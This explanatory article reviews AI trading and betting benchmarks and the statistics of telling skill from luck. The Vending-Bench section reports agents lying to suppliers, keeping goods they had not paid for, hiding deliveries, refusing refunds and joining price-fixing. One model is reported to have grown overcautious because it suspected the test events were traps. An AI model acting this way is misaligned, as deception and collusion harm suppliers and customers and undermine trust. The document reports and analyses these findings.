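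The final balances below come from Nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang, as listed in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000. Other outlets reported slightly different figures. The Asset, a finance magazine, gave returns of 22.88 percent for Qwen and 4.76 percent for DeepSeek, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* put GPT-5's loss at 63 percent. They may have read the live leaderboard at different times. The founder's list is closest to the source, and the differences don't change which two models made money or which came last.

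The closing date mattered far more. *Zero alpha*, a blog post about the contest by magnusross (2025), reports that both DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their money around 27 October. On Friday 31 October, Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025) had DeepSeek first with $14,764 and Qwen second with $13,121. DeepSeek then lost 29 percent in three days, and had a drawdown of nearly half by the close on Monday. It would have won if the contest had ended on the Friday.

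While the two leaders were still far ahead, magnusross simulated traders who picked their trades at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10 percent of them did as well as the best model. With six contestants, the leader's result is even weaker evidence of skill than that figure suggests, because at least one of six independent random traders would do that well about 47 percent of the time. By the end of the season, none of the models stood out from the random traders.

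In Nof1's trial runs, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. Qwen then won the season and GPT-5 came last, as we would expect if large bets had happened to pay off. But this was only one season, with one run per model. Nof1 listed the small sample, the short period and possible bias from its prompt as flaws, and noted that the rankings had changed between trial runs.

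### Season 1.5 and the model that could see its rivals

In the next season, eight models traded American technology stocks in four competitions, with $10,000 in each account. The official season ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that used the trading data. The four settings were an ordinary one, a cautious one called Monk Mode, one called Situational Awareness that had the models react to the competition, and one with high leverage.

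ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 accounts finished in profit and that the models together lost about a third of their capital. The best performer was Grok 4.20, which entered anonymously as the "Mystery Model". The news aggregator Aigazine gives its return in each setting:

| Setting | Grok 4.20's return |
|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | +34.59% |
| Monk Mode | +3.66% |
| Max Leverage | +1.93% |
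| New Baseline (ordinary) | +0.48% |

These four accounts ranked first, fourth, fifth and sixth, which fits ThinkAdvisor's count of six profitable accounts. Their average return is 10.2 percent. Another Aigazine article gives Grok a return of 12.11 percent for the two weeks and an average balance of $11,139 some time later. Trading continued until 12 December, so the figures probably come from different days. That article also lists Qwen3 Max at $5,953 and DeepSeek at $5,940, which means the two models that made money in the first season had each lost about 40 percent in this one.

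Grok's win in the rank-aware setting does not show that seeing how its rivals were doing helped it. Eight of the 32 accounts were in that setting, so even if the settings made no difference, there was a 25 percent chance that the winner would be one of those eight. The chance that Grok's best account would be the rank-aware one was also 25 percent, since one of its four accounts was in that setting.

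The other models' results also give little support to the idea. Four of the six profitable accounts were Grok's, so at least five of the other seven models lost money in the rank-aware setting.

Knowing the standings would mainly give a model that is behind a reason to take more risk, since the standings don't help it predict prices. To detect this effect, Nof1 would have to run each model many times in each setting and compare how widely its results vary, because a single run per setting can't show that variation.

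During the first season, Nof1 said it was close to finalising Season 2, with an improved prompt and more statistical rigour. The day after that season ended, ForkLog reported a plan to test several prompts in parallel. Season 1.5 came before Season 2, and ThinkAdvisor was still using it as the main example of the contest in May 2026.

### One model in 3,505 accounts

In DX Terminal Pro, a much larger trading tournament, results varied widely even though every account used the same Qwen model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded real money in 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that usually begin as jokes) for 21 days. The accounts' owners chose settings such as trade size and risk tolerance, and could also write instructions.

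Only 16.2 percent of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. Fees of 2.3 percent per trade made it hard to profit. Still, more than 500 accounts did, and someone who saw only those could easily think the model was a good trader.

The owners' choices may explain some of the differences. Among the 87 owners who used the sliders but never the chat, 41 percent made a profit. But owners weren't randomly assigned to the sliders or the chat, so these 87 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

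In the same team's second system, where agents mostly traded imaginary money at live prices, the owner's settings largely determined the leverage. Each step up a five-point risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and agents mostly followed any leverage their owners named in the instructions. Agents that followed price trends at the highest trading frequency held about 11 percent of the positions but had 62 percent of the exchange's forced closures. Trend-following agents at lower frequencies had none in 411 positions.

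A trading leaderboard can therefore rank settings instead of models. Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions.

### A contest that the boldest models didn't win

In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school gave ten models $100,000 each to trade currencies, precious metals and the S&P 500 at live prices. All had the same tools and leverage settings. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports the results after six weeks.

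| Model | Risk-taking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Relatively high leverage, larger drawdowns | −15.1%, the largest loss |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Relatively high leverage, larger drawdowns | Not among the top three |
| Kimi K2.5 | Careful risk management | Among the top three |
| GPT-5.4 | Low exposure | Roughly broke even |

In its press release, the school names Qwen as the winner, with a return of 9.9 percent, but also credits Kimi with the strongest return. Either way, a careful model finished near the top and a bold one finished last. Frequent trading didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most profitable models made between 500 and 800.

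This is evidence that the boldest agent doesn't always win a profit contest. It is consistent with the mathematics, which predicts that bold agents will finish both first and last more often. With one run per model, the school can't tell whether DeepSeek's strategy was bad or just unlucky. Kimi doesn't seem to be careful by nature either, since the same model made the accidental 98 percent bet on a football match in KellyBench.

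ThinkAdvisor also cites a survey of 11 trading arenas for AI models by the blog Flat Circle. The median model made a profit in only two of them. Low skill could explain this, but so could fees and oversized bets. In the earlier example, the bettor who staked half the bankroll on each of ten fair coin tosses made a profit in only about one run in six, even though none of the predictions were bad. The survey is good evidence that the typical model loses money in these contests, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from bad predictions.

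### Does Vending-Bench reward risk or competence?

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 has to find suppliers online, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

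GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074. That margin is too small for the average to have come from one enormous win. If one run out of five had earned all the money, the standard error would equal the average. Even if the $1,074 is a standard error, which would make it smaller than the spread between runs, individual runs typically differed from the average by only about $2,400, or 15 percent. The spread is 65 percent for the coin bettor who stakes a sensible 20 percent on each of ten tosses. Claude Opus 5 was less consistent than Astra, with a spread of about 42 percent by the same calculation.

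Five runs would probably miss a disaster that happens in one run out of 50, so the small margin doesn't rule out tail risk. But the high scores have a plausible explanation other than gambling. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools steadily throughout the year and get goods at low prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

Some agents also cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of three newer models and examines how they treated suppliers. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or clearly made the number up.

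| Model | Average balance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Lying can raise an agent's profit. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. But Astra came first without lying, so deception isn't necessary for a high score. A dollar saved by fraud raises a profit score as much as a dollar saved by honest bargaining. This problem is separate from gambling, because it would remain even if every agent took the same amount of risk.

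Excessive caution can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also knew that it was in a test and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. Larger orders would have exposed it to larger losses, but it had to take some of that risk to get good prices.

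### When the agents compete for customers

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can cut prices, trade with one another or cooperate, but each is scored separately. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Sol won three of the four. Those wins alone are weak evidence that Sol is better, because if the three models were equally good, there would still be a one in three chance of one of them winning at least three games. The evidence is stronger because Sol also did best of the three when each ran a machine alone.

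The solo and Arena versions don't always rank models the same way. In July, Claude Opus 5 led the solo leaderboard with $11,182 but came second in an Arena game with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The $11,182 is the average of five solo runs, though TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as a result of competition.

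Agents that competed with each other could also raise profits by fixing prices, without managing better or betting more. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part in it.

### A first place for doing almost nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a contest in which AI agents ran real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 per company and had 77 hours to make a profit. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each company's result.

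| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, but Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

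A mean-profit score favours large stakes only when the agent has an edge. When every attempt to make money loses money, the same score favours the agent that tries least. A model that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Claude was the only one to find more than one paying customer. The ranking did not count this, though a company choosing a model to run a shop would probably want to know it.

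## Do models gamble on purpose, or do they size their bets badly?

In KellyBench, the football betting test by Grady and colleagues, most of the losses seem to have come from bad forecasts and mistakes in setting stakes. A final balance doesn't show whether an agent took a risk deliberately, but the researchers could also read each model's reasoning and code alongside its bets. In other experiments, some models took more risk when their goal changed, but it is hard to tell whether they were responding to an incentive or to the wording of a prompt.

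### The football results

Each of the five models bet its way through the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

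Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in ruin. The researchers asked the models to maximise the long-term growth of the bankroll. The reward was log growth, which is minus infinity for a run that loses everything, so an agent that chose its stakes to raise this score would never have risked ruin. A model that found no good bets could have staked a penny on each matchday and kept nearly all of its money.

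Grady and colleagues think the losses came mainly from poor forecasts and that bad risk management made the losses worse. On the first day of one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1 percent chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds paid eight times the stake, which implies a chance of 12.5 percent at most. By its own estimate, Claude had an edge of 0.401 × 8 − 1, or about 220 percent. At odds of 7–1, Kelly's rule gives a stake of about 32 percent of the bankroll. Claude cautiously staked a quarter of that, about 8 percent of its money, and lost. But its estimate was very bad, and if the bookmaker was right, the correct stake was zero.

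### Plans the models didn't follow

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in seven of the 25 runs the agent wrote code for it and never used that code when betting. In nine runs the agent had no principled rule for sizing its stakes, though the two counts may overlap.

Kimi made its accidental bet on Burnley against Luton in a run of this kind, which was about 16 percent in profit until then. The unused function would have staked a quarter of the Kelly fraction, and nothing on a bet without an edge.

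Gemini's three ruined runs went wrong in different ways. One placed 13 bets worth 38 percent of its bankroll on the second matchday and never recovered. Another lowered its minimum expected return to −10 percent, so it accepted bets that would lose money on average by its own estimates, which makes no sense even for an agent whose only goal is mean profit. The third staked a flat £10 on each bet from an unscaled starting bankroll of £220, and afterwards described its bankruptcy as meeting the system's objective.

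One Kimi run is harder to explain as an error. Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked its whole balance on what turned out to be its last bet. An agent that wanted the highest expected balance, and believed it had an edge, would do the same. But losing an all-in bet leaves nothing to stake on another, so the timing doesn't show that Kimi gambled because the season was ending.

The two models that avoided ruin mostly kept to a staking rule. Claude Opus 4.6 used a set share of the Kelly stake, between 15 and 25 percent, and GPT-5.4 usually staked a fixed 4 to 8 percent of its bankroll. They also made better forecasts than the other three, so the staking rules may not be the only reason they avoided ruin. Luck still mattered a great deal. In GPT-5.4's best run, a single bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa at odds of 10 earned about £35,000 on the scaled bankroll, slightly more than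 the profit of the whole run.

### Did better methods prevent ruin?

Grady and colleagues consulted people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds and wrote a 52-point rubric for grading each run's methods. It covers, for example, whether the agent uses Kelly staking and whether it adjusts for newly promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 26.5 percent of the points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, 8.8 percent. About 55 percent of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer ended in ruin, compared with about 8 percent of those that scored 11 to 18.

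This relationship is partly circular, because the rubric gives points for careful staking. In a small but more informative follow-up, the researchers showed the rubric to Claude Opus 4.6 in three extra runs. Its score rose to 55 percent, and its average loss was 0.7 percent, compared with 11.2 percent in the main test. The goal hadn't changed, so the result suggests that Claude had been losing money because it didn't know or didn't think of better methods, though three runs are too few to be sure.

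A person with two years of experience in football modelling scored 73.1 percent on the rubric and made a 5.1 percent profit. This person placed only 39 bets in the season, while Gemini averaged 360. According to the person's own model, those 39 bets still had a 38 percent chance of losing money overall.

### How the choice of average changes Gemini's result

The paper's headline table averages final balances, although the reward was log growth. This matters most for Gemini, whose five runs returned +33.7 percent, −63.6 percent, and −100 percent three times. Its average final balance was £34,029, of which the profitable run contributed about £26,700. Kimi came last, with an average of £10,421.

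The order reverses if we compare medians. Gemini's median balance is zero, while Kimi's is about £11,400 because only two of its runs went broke.

Average log growth is minus infinity for any model with even one ruined run, so GLM-5, which has one, ties with Gemini, which has three. To separate them, we can count a ruined agent as having a penny left from its unscaled £220. The average log growth is then about −2.4 for GLM-5, −5.1 for Kimi and −6.1 for Gemini. Whether or not Gemini gambled on purpose, it ranks second by best run, fourth by average money and last by this version of log growth.

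### Trading agents that ignored volatility

The trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied also sized their positions badly. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions in perpetual futures into six equal groups by the asset's price volatility over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, but the median leverage was 5 in every group.

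Under the formula for the best leverage, $m/s^2$, a 5.7-fold rise in volatility $s$ should cut leverage by a factor of about 32 if the expected return $m$ stays the same. The agents even took slightly larger positions, measured in dollars, in more volatile assets. Their median return fell from about −0.1 percent in the least volatile group to −1 percent in the most volatile, and the share of positions that the exchange forcibly closed rose from 0.7 to 4.3 percent.

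Forced closures made up 3.2 percent of all positions but 74 percent of gross losses. Most of them happened to agents whose owners had set them to follow trends and trade at the highest frequency. That group included 70 agents, so a few outliers can't explain the pattern. Barton and colleagues conclude that the risk came from choices made at setup, not from a series of bad decisions during trading.

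The models' constant leverage of 5 looks more like a default than a deliberate gamble. An agent gambling on a small chance of a huge gain would take volatility into account, because volatility determines how large the gain can be. The agents' owners may have wanted the risk, in which case the agents were gambling on their behalf.

Making agents think about the danger didn't help either. In 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, agents stated how far the price could move before a forced closure, but they chose the same position sizes as in other turns. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8 percent of these positions, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest. The researchers calculated that automatic exits at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position, mostly by preventing very large losses. Most of these accounts held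 imaginary money, and the simulated exchange closed positions roughly half as readily as a real one would, so real traders would probably have lost more to forced closures.

### Betting habits

Models set their stakes differently even on the same bets. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models bet on the tournament's 104 matches. Grok's stakes correlated strongly with its confidence in its pick (0.85) but only weakly with its estimated edge (0.13), although Kelly's rule depends on that edge. Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident, often on picks that went against the market, and was the only model to lose money overall.

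Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a budget of $100. If it had a fresh budget for each match, this could have been a good way to maximise expected profit, for the same reason that Kelly's gambler, who gets a dollar to bet each week, should stake all of it. Gemini could equally have had a habit of betting near the limit, and we can't tell from the stakes alone which explanation is right.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models stake play money on yes-or-no predictions. Qwen 3 Max Thinking usually sized its bets roughly in proportion to its edge, but in the first round of one run it staked the minimum on every question. In three runs, arithmetic errors led Mistral and Grok models to stake slightly more than their whole bankroll.

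*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on poker games in which models played first at tables of six copies of the same model and then against other models. Four of them, including Claude and DeepSeek, showed no significant change in how often they took part in hands or how proactively they played. This stability is weak evidence against the idea that models choose their risks strategically, since the best way to play poker doesn't always change much with the opponents.

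### Experiments that changed the goal

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six fairly small or old models $100 and a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so a bet lost 10 percent of its value on average. The models could stop at any time, and stopping immediately gave the highest expected balance.

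When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than about 3 percent of its games. When the models could choose any stake between $5 and $100, they went bankrupt in between 5 and 72 percent of games, depending on the model. Larger stakes were only part of the reason. The researchers gave one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Bankruptcy | Average stake | Average rounds played |
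|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | $68 | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 15.1 |

The model went bankrupt far more often when it could change its stake after a loss, even though its bets were smaller. With a fixed $70 stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could change the stake, it always bet again. Across all six models, a loss raised the share of the balance at stake by an average of 58 percent when the models chose their own bets. With fixed $10 bets, the share rose by 10 percent, only because the balance had shrunk. Martingale betting is also based on chasing losses, but these models did it without any score that rewarded a smooth record.

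Some of this gambling was probably a failure to act on the odds. When the prompt stated that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best, the share of games ending in bankruptcy fell from 32 percent to 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 82 percent to 47 percent for LLaMA.

A second experiment comes closer to testing strategy, because it varied the goal. Some prompts told the model to maximise its reward, and others asked it to set its own target balance. In each round, the model could stop or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average. In the runs with LLaMA and Gemma, the average loss was 10 percent of the stake for every gamble. The least risky gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest paid nine times the stake 10 percent of the time.

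Telling the models to maximise their reward did not change the bankruptcy rate, which stayed at about 19 percent of games. Asking them to set a target raised the rate to about 36 percent and increased the share of choices that went to the widest gamble from 26–32 percent to 38–42 percent.

A target can make a wide gamble the better choice. Suppose an agent has $100, wants $900 and can stake as much as it likes. If it stakes everything on the widest gamble, it has a 10 percent chance of reaching $900. If it stakes everything on the narrowest gamble each time, it needs four wins in a row and has about a 6 percent chance. So the models may have been responding sensibly to the goals they had set themselves.

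Other results fit this explanation less well. By a strict count, the models raised their targets during play in 25 to 37 percent of games, so in many games they weren't working towards a fixed goal. The effect on bankruptcy also varied, from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to almost nothing for Gemma. In the slot-machine game, LLaMA and Gemma staked a larger share of their balance when the prompt told them to maximise their reward, although stopping would have done that.

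Lee and colleagues also took the average difference between these two models' internal states before bold bets and before cautious ones, and added it to the internal state during play. The models then bet more. This shows that researchers can influence bet sizes by changing a model's internal state, but it doesn't show what a model is trying to achieve when it bets.

### Does being behind make a model take risks?

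Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models compete in a race that awards a prize to whoever is ahead at the end. In each round, a player can move one step safely or 1.5 steps at some risk. If the winner has made many risky moves, it may lose everything it has earned, including the prize. The losers keep their smaller earnings no matter how much risk they took.

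In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made the risky move 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made it about 85 percent of the time in any position. When the prompt described the player as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano instead made the risky move more often when it was leading (63 percent of the time) than when it was last (50 percent).

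These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't assign positions at random. Risky moves carry a player into the lead, so leaders tend to be players that take risks anyway. Pham and colleagues think this explains the reversal. A different bias could explain the original pattern. They counted players tied for first as leaders, so when everyone in a race always moves safely, every player counts as a cautious leader, which makes leaders look more cautious overall.

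The wording of the prompt affected how often models made risky moves much more than position did. Changing a player's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of risky moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models may also be unable to work out a strategy for this game at all. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The researchers didn't report the same check for the two GPT models.

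In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had 341 people play the two-player version of this game, and players who had fallen behind were also more likely to make the risky move. This finding is more convincing because risky moves put people ahead, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. But players' choices also depended heavily on their opponent's previous move, and a risky move by the opponent is what leaves a player behind.

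### Training on profit

A model could also learn to gamble in training, without reasoning about the score. *Trade-R1* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on realised profit alone can encourage a model to exploit volatility instead of learning to reason well. It makes this criticism of an earlier system, Trading-R1.

That system's reward differs from raw profit, however. According to *Trading-R1* (2025), the model makes one of five calls, from strong sell to strong buy, and its reward depends on how the asset then performs relative to the market. The reward has an upper limit, so an enormous gain earns no more than a large one, and the penalty for a call in the wrong direction is larger than the reward for a correct one. Each call also earns its own reward, with no bankroll to lose. This encourages gambling on rare, huge wins much less than rewarding mean profit would.

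The closest evidence on mean-profit training is the coin game by Baumann and colleagues, where the trained agents staked too much, but those agents weren't language models. A direct experiment would train two copies of a language model on the same bets, one on mean profit and one on log growth, and then compare their stakes on new bets. If the first copy staked more, training on mean profit would have made it gamble, even if it never mentioned the score in its reasoning.

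### A test for strategic gambling

An agent gambles strategically if its stakes change with the scoring rule or its rank while its information stays the same. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and one toss left of a coin that it knows will land heads 60 percent of the time. It doesn't have to forecast anything, and the best stake depends only on the score:

| Score | Best stake on heads |
|---|---|
| Log growth | $2,000 |
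| Mean final balance | $10,000 |
| First place only, against a rival who has finished with $9,000 | Less than $1,000 |
| First place only, against a rival who has finished with $14,000 | More than $4,000 |

An agent with a fixed betting habit would stake about the same amount in all four cases. A strategic agent that was bad at arithmetic might get the best amounts wrong, but it should still bet more against the richer rival than against the poorer one. The evaluator would have to choose the score and the rival's balance at random, which Nof1 didn't do in Alpha Arena's rank-aware setting.

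A change in stakes could still have other causes. The evaluator should first check that the model can calculate the result of each bet, and try several wordings of the same rules, since descriptions of the player had large effects in the race game. It would also help to show some agents their rank in a test where rank earns nothing. If an agent still took more risk when it was behind, as the finance professionals studied by Kirchler and colleagues did, it would be reacting to the ranking itself and not to the prize. The evaluator should also compare the stake the model decided on with the one it placed, so that an accident like Kimi's doesn't count as a strategy.

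The test would need many repetitions, because models' choices vary so much at random that a single pair of runs under two different scores would show very little. Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded trading situations three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 percent of the situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95 percent.

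## How much evidence separates skill from luck?

A few weeks of trading provide almost no evidence of skill, however many trades an agent makes. This is mainly because the evidence in a record of returns grows with the square root of the record's length, so doubling the evidence requires a record four times as long.

### Years matter more than trades

The t-statistic of a record is the average return (above the risk-free rate) divided by its standard error, the typical error that chance causes in the average. For $n$ returns with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, point out that the t-statistic is therefore the Sharpe ratio per period multiplied by $\sqrt n$. In yearly terms, where $SR$ is the yearly Sharpe ratio and $y$ is the number of years,

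$$t \approx SR \times \sqrt{y}$$

Researchers usually call a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 significant, and an agent without skill gets one about 5 percent of the time. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, roughly what the S&P 500 achieved from 1992 to 1999, needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Over 17 days, the length of Alpha Arena's first season, the same ratio gives a t-statistic of about 0.2.

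| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Expected t after 17 days | Years until expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of t above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The last column is longer because an agent whose expected t-statistic is exactly 2 still falls short half the time.

Recording returns more often doesn't make it easier to tell skill from luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, show that an unskilled strategy's estimated yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt y$ after $y$ years, whether the returns are daily or monthly. Over 17 days, the standard deviation is about 4.6. More independent bets help if the agent has an edge on each, but only by raising its true Sharpe ratio.

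A statistically significant result does not mean that an agent has a 95 percent chance of being skilled. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors. Suppose 5 of 100 agents have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest have no skill. After four years, an average of about 2.5 skilled agents and 2.2 unskilled ones will have a t-statistic above 2, so nearly half of the agents that pass are lucky rather than skilled.

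### Where the rule fails

The rule fails worst for strategies with tail risk. Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's imaginary seller of crash insurance, had a t-statistic of about 5.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence of skill. A martingale bettor that has not yet failed has an infinite t-statistic, because its profits never vary. Foster and Young proved that more frequent reports wouldn't solve the problem.

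Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* adjusts for lopsided returns and heavy tails, so a strategy with occasional large losses needs a longer record to pass. But an evaluator has to estimate these features from the same record, and if a large loss hasn't happened yet, the correction will be too small.

The rule also assumes that returns are independent. If good weeks tend to follow good weeks, a year contains fewer than 52 independent results. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) cites Lo (2002), which shows that scaling a Sharpe ratio by the square root of time can then mislead. Markets also alternate between calm and volatile periods. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different formula for such markets and shows that the usual one holds only under restrictions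 on how returns behave.

### The best of many entrants

The winner of a contest needs stronger evidence than an agent chosen in advance, because the best result in a large field is usually partly luck. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the best of $N$ independent, unskilled entrants. If their results follow a bell curve around zero, the best one is expected to lie

$$E_N \approx (1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

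standard deviations above the average. Here $c$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve that a result falls below with probability $p$.

Suppose unskilled agents each start with $10,000 and have an expected profit of zero. The table compares a field of 10 of these agents with a field of 100.

| | 10 entrants | 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Best result, in standard deviations | 1.57 | 2.53 |
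| Winner's balance if results typically vary by $500 | $10,800 | $11,300 |
| Winner's balance if results typically vary by $3,000 | $14,700 | $17,600 |
| Winner's yearly Sharpe ratio after 17 days | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance that at least one entrant has t above 2 | 21% | 90% |

When agents take bigger risks, the winner's result is more impressive, and in a mixed field the winner is nearly always one of the risk-takers. If results vary by $500 for 90 of the 100 agents and by $3,000 for the other ten, one of those ten comes first about 98 percent of the time.

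Entrants who hold similar positions share some of their luck, so they count as a smaller number of independent entrants. In M6, the best investment score was about 2.1 standard deviations above zero, while the best of 163 independent, unskilled teams would reach about 2.7 on average. Many teams held similar portfolios, so the fair benchmark is somewhat lower than 2.7, but the result fits Staněk's finding that the scores were consistent with equal skill.

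Selection also happens before a contest, when a developer tries many prompts or settings and keeps the best. Bailey and colleagues calculate that, with five years of data, the best of 45 independent attempts can be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of the strategies has any skill. Harvey and Liu show that if a developer tries ten unskilled strategies, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.05 is about 40 percent.

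Investors often deal with this by halving any Sharpe ratio from a historical simulation. Harvey and Liu think this is a serious mistake, because very high ratios over long periods should be cut by less than half and marginal ones by more. In their example, a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years falls to 0.32 if it was the best of 200 attempts.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine the correction for selection with the correction for unusual returns. An evaluator first calculates a hurdle, the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of $N$ unskilled attempts:

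$$S_0 = \sqrt{V}\,E_N$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts. More attempts raise the hurdle, and so does a wider spread between them. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-k_3S+\frac{k_4-1}{4}S^2}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, $n$ is the number of returns, $k_3$ is their skewness (negative when the extreme results are mostly losses) and $k_4$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for heavy tails. $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. A value of 0.95 means that an agent whose true Sharpe ratio was only $S_0$ would do this well 5 percent of the time.

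Suppose an agent has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 after one year of daily returns that follow a bell curve. If it was the only entrant, its value is 0.98. If it was the best of 10 whose Sharpe ratios varied only by chance, the hurdle is 1.57 and the value drops to 0.67. For the best of 100, the hurdle is 2.53 and the value is 0.30, so the winner did worse than luck alone would predict. The best of 100 would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach a value of 0.95.

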